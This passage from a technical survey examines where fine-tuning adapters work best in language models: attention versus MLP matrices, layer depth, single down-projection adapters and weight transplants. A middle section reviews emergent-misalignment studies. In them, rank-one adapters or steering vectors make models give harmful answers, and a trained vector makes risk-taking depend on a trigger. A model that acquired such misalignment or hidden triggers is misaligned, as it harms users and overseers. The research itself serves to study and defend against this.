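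In Llama, attention adapters of rank 256 did clearly worse than MLP adapters of rank 128, even though they had twice the rank and slightly more parameters (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion). Adapting attention and the MLPs together at rank 256 (0.70 billion parameters) was no better than adapting the MLPs alone at the same rank (0.49 billion). Attention-only adapters also did worse in the Qwen model, on a small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Schulman and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to compare the size of the MLP adapters' advantage with other studies.

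The attention adapters' worse results in reinforcement learning can't be due to a lack of capacity. The model learns only whether each answer was correct, which is about one bit per answer. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while even rank-1 adapters on Llama's attention matrices have about 850,000 parameters.

Thinking Machines Lab offers a possible explanation based on gradients. Let gᵢ be the gradient of token i's log-probability with respect to the trained weights. A small training step on token j changes the log-probability of token i roughly in proportion to

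K(i, j) = gᵢ · gⱼ

This is a sum over all the trained weights, so the matrices with the most weights usually contribute most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLPs hold 81 percent of the weights in each layer. Training with MLP adapters therefore starts out much like full fine-tuning, while attention adapters leave out most of the sum.

If this is right, MLP adapters do better because MLPs are large, not because of what MLP neurons do. The advantage should then be smaller in older models such as GPT-2, whose MLPs are smaller relative to attention. This may help explain why attention-only adapters, which Hu and colleagues chose for simplicity, became common practice. Training models that differ only in MLP width would test the explanation.

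The developers of PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, ran a smaller comparison, recorded in SemanticDiff's *Method comparison*. Rank-10 adapters on the gate, up and down projections had higher test accuracy than rank-32 adapters on the query and value projections, which scored 48.2 percent with about the same number of parameters. However, the comparison left out the attention output projection.

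### Adapters that store documents

An adapter can also store the contents of a single document. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 20 stories and 20 patient records, using Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The base model generated four short questions and answers for every 64 words of a document, and the adapter learned to give the answers without the text in the prompt. Zuo and colleagues then asked the benchmark's own questions while deleting more and more of the document from the model's key-value cache. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

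When none of the document remained, adapters raised the score by 0.13 to 0.21. In a comparison of adapter placements, MLP adapters scored 0.207 on the stories and 0.231 on the patient records, while adapters on all the matrices scored 0.208 and 0.221. Attention adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than MLP adapters.

Zuo and colleagues don't report matching parameter counts or searching over learning rates. At equal rank, the MLP adapters would have about twice as many parameters as the attention adapters, which might explain why attention adapters alone did worse. But size can't explain why adding attention adapters to MLP adapters didn't consistently improve results. A more likely reason is that the task depends little on attention, since the prompt no longer contains the facts. In search ranking, where the model must compare a document with a query, the attention part of the update mattered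 more.

The training data mattered more than the adapters' placement. Adapters trained on a document's raw text, instead of on questions and answers, scored little better than the base model did without the document.

### The case for the attention output projection

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, argue that the attention output projection is the matrix most responsible for reasoning. They compared DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models with the models DeepSeek fine-tuned to make them. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the output projection had moved at least twice as far as any other type of matrix, although each MLP matrix in these models has about three to five times as many weights.

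They also ran a weight transplant on the smallest pair, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Weights copied into the base model | AIME'24 problems solved, of 30 | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,421 |
| Attention output | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLP | 0 | 15,532 |
| All (the reasoning model) | 7 | 11,892 |

Copying one type of matrix recovers most of the gain without further training, but the gain is only four problems, about one and a half standard errors. The model with transplanted MLPs broke down into repetition, which may only mean that those MLPs can't work with the base model's attention. In models with 7 billion parameters or more, copying the output projection made answers longer but no longer notably improved performance on difficult mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model lost most of its reasoning when Hu, Ward and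 colleagues replaced its MLPs with the base model's, even though it kept its fine-tuned output projections.

Shao and Wu trained selected weights of the larger Qwen2.5-Instruct models on the 1,000 reasoning examples of s1K. In every run they also trained the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation parameters, because training did not converge otherwise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

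| Weights trained | 32B: AIME'24 | 32B: MATH500 | 32B: GPQA | 14B: AIME'24 | 14B: MATH500 | 14B: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 | 13.3 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| Embeddings etc. only | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 | 13.3 | 72.2 | 41.4 |
| Plus attention output | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 | 26.6 | 84.8 | 48.5 |
| Plus all attention | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 85.4 | 49.0 |
| Everything | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 | 26.6 | 87.2 | 53.0 |

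The best evidence comes from training only the attention output projections. In the larger model, these have about 1.7 billion weights, 5 percent of the total, and training them achieved the full gain on AIME'24 and three quarters of the gain on MATH500. Training the other attention matrices as well brought no consistent improvement. On GPQA, however, training the output projections achieved only a third of the gain in the larger model and under half in the smaller one.

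Shao and Wu didn't train an equally large part of the MLPs for comparison, so their table shows that training the output projections can teach the model much of the task, but not that it works better than training other weights. In Liao and colleagues' image model, even randomly chosen weight changes recovered a sizeable part of the gain. Shao and Wu also used the same learning rate for every run, so it wasn't tuned for either side of the comparison with full fine-tuning.

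Training the output projections could work because it changes the input to every later MLP, and so which neurons fire there.

Shao and Wu also conjecture that the output projections handle reasoning while the other matrices handle conversation. When they set the output projections to zero in layers 5 to 30 of the 64-layer model, it could still hold a conversation, but zeroing the gate, up or down projections produced nonsense. However, zeroing either the output or the value projection switches off a layer's whole attention block, and both gave the same result. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the output projection from that of the rest of attention, and it didn't measure reasoning.

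### Merged image models and selective full training

Attention adapters also outperformed MLP adapters in an image-recognition study by Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned CLIP image models separately on eight tasks, then added the eight weight updates together, scaled by a common factor, to make one model for all the tasks. At three model sizes, the merged models averaged 74.0, 76.3 and 87.1 percent accuracy with attention adapters, compared with 69.2, 71.2 and 82.0 percent with MLP adapters.

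These scores depend on how well each adapter learned its task and on how much the eight updates interfere with one another. Liu and colleagues also report the merged model's accuracy as a share of the separate models' accuracy, so dividing the merged accuracy by that share gives a rough estimate of the separate models' accuracy. For the smallest model, this is 73.95 / 0.842 = 87.8 percent with attention adapters and 69.19 / 0.780 = 88.7 percent with MLP adapters. The estimates for the other two sizes are also nearly equal, with MLP adapters slightly ahead. Attention updates seem to combine better, but there is no sign that attention adapters learn individual tasks better.

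Zhang, Zhu and Lee (2026), in *Hybrid-LoRA*, make a different argument for attention. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, they fully train the matrices that LoRA seems to handle worst, up to 10 percent of the weights, and use rank-16 adapters for the rest. To choose the matrices, they first train adapters everywhere for 500 steps and measure how sensitive the validation loss is to each one. If e₁ to eᵣ are the strengths of an adapter's r directions and g₁ to gᵣ are their gradients, its score on one batch of data is

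s = (1/r) (|e₁g₁| + … + |eᵣgᵣ|)

The final score is the mean of s across batches multiplied by its standard deviation, and the lowest-scoring matrices get full training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, most of these were attention matrices in later layers, while most gate, up and down projections kept their adapters.

With one of the two training algorithms tested, this model scored 81.6 percent on MATH500 and 42.0 percent on AIME'24, almost the same as full fine-tuning (82.0 and 42.0). Fully training every attention matrix did worse, at 79.2 and 34.0 percent, despite using more trainable parameters. So the benefit doesn't come simply from letting the attention weights change more freely.

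A low score means an adapter had little effect on the loss. The late attention matrices may need changes that low rank can't express, as Zhang, Zhu and Lee assume, or they may need hardly any change. The Llama comparison gives some reason to doubt that low rank is the problem, because attention adapters did worse than MLP adapters even at rank 256, a quarter of the full rank of the key and value matrices. Fully training the same number of weights in late MLPs would be a better test. The learning rates may matter too, since the adapters' rate was 25 times that of the fully trained matrices, whereas Schulman and colleagues found a best ratio of about 10.

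### Training one part of the depth

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, divided OLMo 2 models of four sizes into fifths by depth and trained adapters in selected fifths, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table gives the accuracy figures they highlight on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | All layers | Best placement highlighted | Weak placement highlighted |
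|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 19% | – | Last fifth, 13.5% |
| 7B | 28% | Second fifth, 37.5% | – |
| 13B | 27% | Middle three fifths, 30% | First fifth, 22% |
| 32B | 29% | Second and third fifths, 32% | First fifth, 25% |

Zhao and colleagues call the best fifth of the 7B model's layers "upper-middle", but in their notation it is the second fifth from the input. It covers roughly layers 7 to 13 of 32, almost the same layers that Chowdhury and colleagues adapted. The 9.5-point gain over all-layer training is large. The 3-point gains in the bigger models are weaker evidence, because Zhao and colleagues compared the best of several placements with a single baseline. If they used all 1,319 test problems, each difference also has a standard error of about 1.8 points. They do not report learning rates.

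In a finer division of the 13B model into tenths, adapters in each tenth, from first to last, scored 45.0, 45.9, 46.9, 47.6, 47.7, 47.5, 45.0, 42.2, 39.7 and 38.2 percent on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language. The peak is in the centre, but it is only 2.7 points above the first tenth, compared with 9.5 points above the last.

Early layers do even better in *DiaBlo* (2025), which trains blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix instead of low-rank adapters. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B reached 60.7 percent when only layers 0 to 7 were trainable, 58.9 percent with layers 8 to 15, 40.5 percent with layers 16 to 23 and 31.6 percent with layers 24 to 31. Each band has eight layers, so the number of trainable layers doesn't explain the ranking. The two bands in the middle half of the network differ by 18 points, so "middle" is a poor description of where training worked.

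In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) found the opposite order in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They trained only the lowest or the highest layers for mathematics, then tested the model on AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and on MMLU.

| Layers trained | AddSub | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29% | 43.95% |
| Lowest 2 | 3.29% | 40.37% |
| Lowest 6 | 11.14% | 41.71% |
| Highest 2 | 13.42% | 43.85% |
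| Highest 6 | 17.22% | 43.88% |

This test didn't include the middle layers. When only one layer was adapted at a time, deeper layers generally gave larger gains on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. But the base model scored so low on AddSub, whose problems are easy, that it may mostly have failed to give answers in the expected format, which training a few late layers could correct. The drop on MMLU after training just the two lowest layers suggests that the learning rate may have been too high for them. Neither this study nor *DiaBlo* reports a separate search for the best learning rate at each depth, so their results may conflict partly because of the training settings.

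They also use activations to argue that fine-tuning moves task knowledge to higher layers. They added noise to some input tokens, restored the clean activation at one layer and measured how far the probability of the correct output recovered. In the base model, restoring lower layers helped most. In versions fine-tuned for mathematics or code, the most effective layers were higher. As with other evidence from activations, the weight changes that caused this shift may be in earlier layers. The scores are shares of a total, so a fall in the lower layers would look the same as a rise in the higher ones.

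### The layers that change most

When all layers train together, the ones that change most differ from the ones that learn best alone. In the 13B OLMo model, Zhao and colleagues found that the attention matrices changed least in the early layers and increasingly after the midpoint, with about twice as much change in the final layer. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports a similar mismatch across many models. Weight changes grew towards the output, but the changes that correlated best with performance gains were about 60 percent of the way through the network.

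Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output, so late layers change more. This explanation is doubtful if they used Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam rescales each weight's steps and largely cancels differences in gradient size. The pattern also does not appear everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found substantial changes in the query and value projections of Llama 2 7B's lower layers after ordinary LoRA training.

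The size of a change may be a poor guide to its effect, which would help explain the mismatch. A small change in a middle layer alters the input to every later layer, while a change in the last layer can only alter the prediction directly. Late layers may change a lot to adjust wording and format, which affect the loss on many tokens but don't help solve a problem.

Distance also doesn't measure the rank of an update, which is the number of directions in which it changes a matrix. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on code, updates to the middle layers had higher rank than those to the first and last layers, and MLP updates had higher rank than attention updates (results reprinted in HackerNoon's *How Module Type and Rank Impact LoRA's Effectiveness in Model Training*). The middle layers may therefore change in more complex ways even where they move less.

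Zhao and colleagues tried to measure each region's effect directly by swapping blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. In their MMLU example, the swaps changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to rank the layers.

### Where a task can be learned and where training puts it

A network with two weights shows how far a placement test can differ from a keep test. Suppose it computes y = w₂w₁x, with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.25, and the task is to output 4x instead of x. Training either weight alone can solve the whole task, by raising w₁ to 16 or w₂ to 1.

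If w₁ and w₂ train together in small gradient steps, they end at about 4.11 and 0.97. Nearly all the useful change is in w₂, because its gradient is proportional to w₁ and so starts 16 times larger than the gradient of w₁. Keeping only the change to w₂ preserves 96 percent of the gain, while keeping only the change to w₁ preserves 1 percent. The placement test still correctly shows that w₁ can learn the task, but unrestricted training hardly changes it.

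A shared learning rate can hide even this ability. With x = 1, a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 4)² and a learning rate of 0.05, training w₂ alone closes 80 percent of the gap in one step, while training w₁ alone closes only 27 percent in 100 steps. An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that w₁ is a poor choice of weight to train for the task, although it would learn as fast as w₂ at a learning rate 256 times higher.

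Success in a placement test is therefore more informative than failure. Training can work in several places for the same task, sometimes in a single down-projection adapter, so the output projections' success in Shao and Wu's experiment is compatible with the MLPs' advantage in Schulman and colleagues'. Failure means much less unless the experimenter has searched for a suitable learning rate, and the studies of depth don't report such a search. Even a well-tuned comparison of placements can't show where the behaviour is located in an ordinary fine-tune. In Nijasure and colleagues' Llama reranker, for example, MLP adapters learned nearly the whole task when trained alone but carried much less of it when trained alongside attention adapters.

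## Training a single down-projection

A placement test can be as narrow as training one adapter on one matrix. Two lines of research have found that this is enough, one to make models misbehave and the other to adapt them to ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. In both cases the matrix was a down projection, which the hypothesis ranks below gate and up.

### A rank-one adapter that makes a model misbehave

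Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that chat models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This spread from narrow bad examples to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect more cleanly. A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. The team trained theirs on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Soligo treats subject areas as domains, so she counts the effect as broad when training on bad medical advice changes answers unrelated to medicine.

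"Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment" describes a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that uses a single rank-one adapter, on the down projection of layer 24 of 48. This is the paper's smallest version, and the adapter has fewer than 19,000 parameters. Up to about a fifth of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with up to about 40 percent when all the matrices had adapters. About 99 percent of the single-adapter model's answers were coherent, which matters because a badly damaged model can also produce alarming text.

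Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the single-adapter experiment with financial advice, and the adapter again produced misalignment. They asked eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Rao and colleagues then continued training on safe advice. About 40 examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model against a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this apparent robustness disappeared once they matched the lengths. A single down adapter can reliably cause misalignment, but measurements of how quickly the misalignment appears and reverses may partly reflect the length of the training answers.

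### A vector that context switches on

A rank-one down adapter adds a fixed vector B, scaled by A · h, so it is in effect a steering vector whose strength depends on context. If A · h is 4 at the end of a question about savings and 0.2 in the middle of a train timetable, the vector it adds is 20 times larger in the question.

At rank one, the algebra guarantees this, so the result isn't evidence of what training would do with more freedom. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, because their down-projection adapters had rank 64. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where the model has to infer something that no example states. In one task, they trained the model to choose the risky option in many scenarios, then asked it whether it prefers risk or safety.

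Wang and colleagues recorded the vector that the adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the vectors lay along nearly the same line, even though the adapter could have used 64 directions. They also trained steering vectors without an adapter. On three of their four tasks, these worked at least as well as the adapters.

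The fourth task required the model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector that produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though they added it to the last token whether or not the trigger was present. The vector seems to change the last token's queries so that attention retrieves information about risk from the trigger when there is one. When they restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. A change to one layer's MLP output can therefore act through the attention of later layers, whose weights have not changed.

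Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, compared a rank-one adapter on one layer's down-projection with adapters on all matrices in all layers. They tested whether fine-tuned models could describe their own trained behaviour, such as writing insecure code or steering a conversation until the other player says a secret word. The table gives the share of answers that described the trained behaviour.

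| Trained behaviour | Best single layer | One down adapter | Adapters everywhere | Trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 19 of 42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 6 of 64 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 16 of 46 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 16 of 46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The single adapter did about as well on the two simpler behaviours and somewhat worse on the word game. Picking the best layer for each task slightly favours the single adapter.

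The steering account fits emergent misalignment less well. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, trained a vector to make a model write one piece of harmful code, and the same vector made harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely. But in *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, Pepe and Tipirneni (2025) trained adapters on one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, averaged the changes these made to the activations, and found that the resulting vectors only partly reproduced the adapters' effect. To get as much misalignment, they had to scale the vectors up by 20 to 150 times, which made the answers less coherent than the adapters did. The adapters covered a whole layer rather than just its down projection, so they could have learned something more complex than adding a single vector.

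### The depths that work

Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that single-layer adapters produced the most general misalignment in layers 20 to 28 of 48. With an adapter in one of layers 29 to 31, the model sometimes learned the bad advice without the broader misbehaviour, but learned it poorly. Beyond layer 31, rank-one adapters in a single layer no longer worked.

Pepe and Tipirneni found a similar limit. In their 64-layer model, adapters in layers 21 and 41 had strong effects, one in layer 31 had a moderate effect, and one in layer 51 had almost none. Layer 41 is at about the same relative depth as layer 31 in the smaller model. The weaker effect at layer 31 of the 64-layer model doesn't fit a single central peak, but it may be chance because they tested only four layers.

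A late limit makes sense if the adapter works by steering, because its vector has to act through later layers, and few remain near the output.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues also took a fine-tune with adapters in every layer and removed those in the first 12 and last 12 layers. This reduced misalignment by only about 25 percent, so the adapters in the central half of the network were enough to produce about three quarters of it. The result is fairly direct support for the claim about middle layers, but it doesn't show how much misalignment the outer 24 layers could produce on their own. That could be well over a quarter if the two halves are partly redundant.

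The best layer differs for other behaviours. Wang and colleagues got their best results for risk-taking in layer 22 of the 46 they adapted, for identifying Tokyo from its distances to other cities in layer 15, and for describing the function 3x + 2 in layer 2. The last two tasks require the model to attach a meaning to a made-up name. An early adapter may help because the later layers can then process the name as though it were familiar. Bozoukov and colleagues' best layer for insecure code was also very early, so even when one down-projection adapter is enough, the best place for it is not always a middle layer.

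Steering experiments by Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, point to middle-to-late layers. They averaged the difference in activations between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and its base model, then added this average to the base model's activations. But they measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, and emergent misalignment mostly shows up in harmful answers to harmless questions. Rao and colleagues got little signal from one of the same benchmarks for this reason. The two depth results may therefore concern different behaviours.

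### Why this does not rank the down projection first

Turner, Soligo and colleagues chose the down projection because it writes directly to the residual stream, which makes the learned direction easy to study. They showed that a down adapter can cause misalignment, but not that a gate or up adapter would have done worse.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal training, where down adapters did noticeably worse than the others despite being in every layer. Scale may partly explain the difference. The misalignment adapter has α = 256 at rank one, so its output is multiplied by 256, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman's factor at rank one was 16. This fits the suspicion that the training settings they used for all adapters were too weak for down adapters. The tasks and learning rates may also have contributed, so only a direct comparison would settle the question.

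When training can also change attention, attention heads carry misalignment too. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced the outputs of five attention heads with the base model's outputs for the same text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers among the 144 in each condition.

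| Training data | No heads replaced | Five selected heads | Five random heads, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Coherence did not fall. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models, and all the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22 (counting from 0), though the search covered only layers 0 to 22. These heads clearly matter, but their changed behaviour need not come from changed attention weights. The base model's head outputs also lack the effects of all MLP updates in earlier layers, so the heads may just pass on a signal that those MLPs produce.

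Blocking one route doesn't necessarily prevent misalignment either. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified features at layer 20 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment when used for steering. They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for moving those features in the harmful direction. The penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of training data, and the model still learned the narrow bad behaviour almost as well as it did without the penalty. But misalignment came back with much longer training, apparently through other features or layers.

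The training method can also change which internal mechanism produces a behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-32B. It found a direction that causes misalignment, but whether fine-tuning used that direction depended on the method. An adapter confined to one matrix may therefore be a poor guide to how full fine-tuning produces the same behaviour.

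### A gradient score for placing one adapter

In the second line of research, Zhang, He and colleagues chose the down projection by measurement. Their May 2026 paper, *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, proposed DomLoRA, which scores every matrix before training and puts one adapter on a high-scoring down projection. The score estimates how large an adapter's gradient will be at the first training step.

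For one training example, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The adapted matrix is W₀ + sBA, where s = α/r. A small change dB alters it by s dB A, and a small change dA alters it by sB dA, so the two gradients are

∇_B = s G Aᵀ and ∇_A = s Bᵀ G

B starts at zero, which makes ∇_A zero, so at first only B has a gradient. A starts with independent random entries between −1/√d_in and 1/√d_in, where d_in is the width of the matrix's input. Each entry has mean 0 and variance 1/(3d_in). In the product AᵀA, each diagonal entry is a sum of r squares and averages r/(3d_in), while every other entry averages zero. The expected squared length of B's gradient is therefore

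score = (s² r / 3d_in) × average of ‖G‖²

where the average is over training examples. If all adapters have the same rank and scale, only the squared gradient and the input width matter. In Qwen3-8B, the down projection's input is three times as wide as that of the gate or up projection, so it needs three times the squared gradient to get the same score.

Zhang and colleagues scored every attention and MLP matrix in two models. The down projection of layer 6 scored highest in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, and that of layer 1 scored highest in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again counting from 0. On one dataset, Qwen's layer 6 matrix accounted for 15 to 18 percent of the total score across 252 matrices. Each matrix ranked first in its model on all four datasets, which covered instructions, conversation, mathematics and code, and kept that rank throughout training. Both layers are well before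 the central half of the network.

### The outlier neuron behind the peak

The gradient of a down projection is a sum over tokens,

G = Σ δ_t h_tᵀ

where h_t holds the neuron activations that enter the matrix and δ_t is the error signal, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The column of G that belongs to neuron j is Σ δ_t h_tj, so a neuron with enormous activations can have an enormous gradient.

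Each of the two winning matrices has one such neuron. It accounts for 92 percent of the squared activations and 91 percent of the squared gradient in Qwen's layer 6, and for 93 and 97 percent in Llama's layer 1. Both are probably the kind of neuron that Sun and colleagues found producing the extreme residual-stream values in Llama 2 7B.

The error signal also has to be strong, and it weakens towards the output. The largest neuron in Qwen's layer 35 has about 17 times the squared activation of the largest in layer 6, but the error signal is about 600 times weaker and the score is 38 times lower. Layer 0 has the strongest error signal, but its largest neuron's squared activation is 274 times lower than layer 6's, and its score is 335 times lower. Zhang and colleagues don't know why high activation and a strong error signal coincide at layer 6 in Qwen and layer 1 in the other model.

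The score therefore shows where a small weight change would affect the loss most. The best place to learn a task may be elsewhere, and the score is even weaker evidence of where ordinary fine-tuning stores it. If training uses Adam, which rescales each weight's steps, a large initial gradient doesn't guarantee faster learning. The placement has to be justified by how well the trained models perform.

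### Better scores than adapters everywhere

Zhang and colleagues compared a rank-64 adapter on the chosen matrix with rank-64 adapters on all the matrices. The single adapter has about a million parameters, and the full set has about 170 million. The table gives averages over several benchmarks. For the last row, they trained separate models for mathematics, code and conversation.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Adapters everywhere | One down adapter |
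|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general instructions | 67.7 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 61.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, code, conversation | 59.7 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

In both general-instruction comparisons, training adapters everywhere lowered the model's average score. Llama's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 85.3 to 77.9, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 50.4 to 41.2. Training a single adapter mostly avoided these losses. It raised Llama's average slightly, but the gain came entirely from TruthfulQA, and the average on the other five benchmarks fell slightly.

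The last row is better evidence of learning. Competition mathematics rose from 43.2 to 48.2 with the single adapter and to 48.4 with adapters everywhere, and the two setups also scored about the same on both coding benchmarks. Adapting one early down projection was thus enough for the model to learn what it learned from adapting more than 200 matrices. But the single adapter's lead came entirely from grade-school mathematics and conversation, where adapters everywhere had again made the model worse.

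Part of the advantage may therefore come from changing the model less, regardless of where the adapter is. This is supported by the results for NoRM, a variant of LoRA that removes apparent noise from the updates. With adapters everywhere, NoRM averaged 69.5 for Qwen on general-instruction benchmarks and 65.1 for Llama on mathematics, code and conversation benchmarks, both slightly higher than with the single ordinary adapter. Restricting NoRM to the single down projection lowered these averages by 0.2 and 0.3, respectively.

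Zhang and colleagues trained a single adapter on each of four other Llama matrices to test whether the location matters. The gradient scores are relative to the highest score.

| Adapted matrices | Gradient score | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Down, layer 1 | 1.00 | 63.0 |
| Value, layer 0 | 0.58 | 61.0 |
| Value, layer 1 | 0.52 | 59.6 |
| Value, layer 9 | 0.11 | 57.4 |
| Attention output, layer 11 | 0.11 | 55.8 |
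| All attention | – | 60.2 |
| All MLP | – | 60.1 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama averages 60.0 on these benchmarks, so only two of the five single adapters improved it by any margin. The two lowest did more harm than adapting all the attention or MLP matrices. Training few parameters is evidently not enough to protect a model, and where the adapter is placed seems to matter too.

The averages rise and fall with the gradient score, but five of 224 matrices is a small sample. The adapters also differ in size: the down adapter has 3.6 times as many parameters as a value adapter and more than twice as many as an attention output adapter. The matrices with low scores are also the deeper ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of score from that of depth.

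The main gap in the evidence on the gate and up hypothesis is that Zhang and colleagues compared the single down-projection only with attention matrices. They did not train a lone adapter on a gate projection, an up projection or any MLP matrix in the middle layers. Gate and up projections had low gradient scores throughout both networks, but the up projection did best in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal training, so a low score is weak evidence that a lone adapter on either projection would fail.

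## Transplanting the weights of instruction-tuned models

Weight transplants are better evidence of where ordinary training puts a behaviour than single adapters are, because the transplanted weights come from a model whose training was not confined to one matrix.

### A very small graft

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for a very small set of weights that would carry a skill across. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model, on 13 tasks such as recognising the sentiment of a review. For each task they then learned a mask γ, which is 1 for every weight to copy and 0 for the rest:

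θ_graft = θ_base + γ ⊙ (θ_tuned − θ_base)

With 4,096 training examples per class, copying fewer than 8,500 weights (about 0.01 percent) kept at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. That figure slightly overstates how much was kept, because guessing alone gets some answers right. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 84.7 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent, so copying the weights kept 91 percent of the improvement over guessing.

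Most of the copied weights were in the attention value projections, the first matrix of each MLP and the normalisation parameters. For most tasks, they clustered in the middle layers. These results support the claim about depth and favour the MLP's input side over its output side, but they can't separate the gate projection from the up projection because RoBERTa's MLPs have no gates.

The sparse grafts worked in models trained with plain gradient descent, but in single-task models trained with the AdamW optimiser they worked only when a penalty discouraged the weights from moving. The mask was also fitted to the task's data. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to graft takes about 125,000 bits of information, so the choice of weights may contribute to the skill. The result shows that a tiny sufficient set exists, but there may be many others.

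### An internal direction as a yardstick

*Weight Patching* transplants the weights of whole neurons and attention heads in models with gated MLPs. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, and did most of the detailed work on the 3B model, which has 28 layers. They used six instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check: write only in capitals, avoid commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, highlight sections, and put the answer in quotation marks.

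The 3B model has about 229,000 neurons, and copying one of them will rarely change the text of an answer. The researchers therefore measured progress inside the model:

1. They ran the instruction-tuned model on several hundred prompts with the instruction and again without it. The average difference in the residual stream, at one chosen token position, gave a direction v for each layer.
2. They added each layer's direction to the base model and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed.
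3. They kept the direction from a layer where this worked well. Their default was layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, 20 of 32 in the 8B model and 27 of 40 in the 13B model.
4. They scored any model by the similarity F between its residual stream at that layer and token and the direction v.

Copying a component c into the base model then has the recovery score

E(c) = average of (F_copied − F_base) / (F_tuned − F_base)

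For example, if the similarity is 0.20 in the base model and 0.70 in the tuned one, a neuron that raises it to 0.25 has a score of 0.1.

The measure is reasonable for these six instructions, because adding the direction brought the base models close to the tuned models' accuracy and sometimes slightly above it. The other IFEval instructions produced directions too weak to use. The results therefore apply to formatting rules that a single direction can control, and other instructions may work differently.

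Copying a neuron means copying its gate weights, its up weights and its column of the down projection. For an attention head, the researchers copied only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share their keys and values. This puts attention at a disadvantage in any comparison with neurons, because it leaves out the value projections, where Panigrahi and colleagues found many of their useful weights.

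### A gradient approximation

Testing every neuron this way is slow, so the researchers also used an estimate that needs only gradients:

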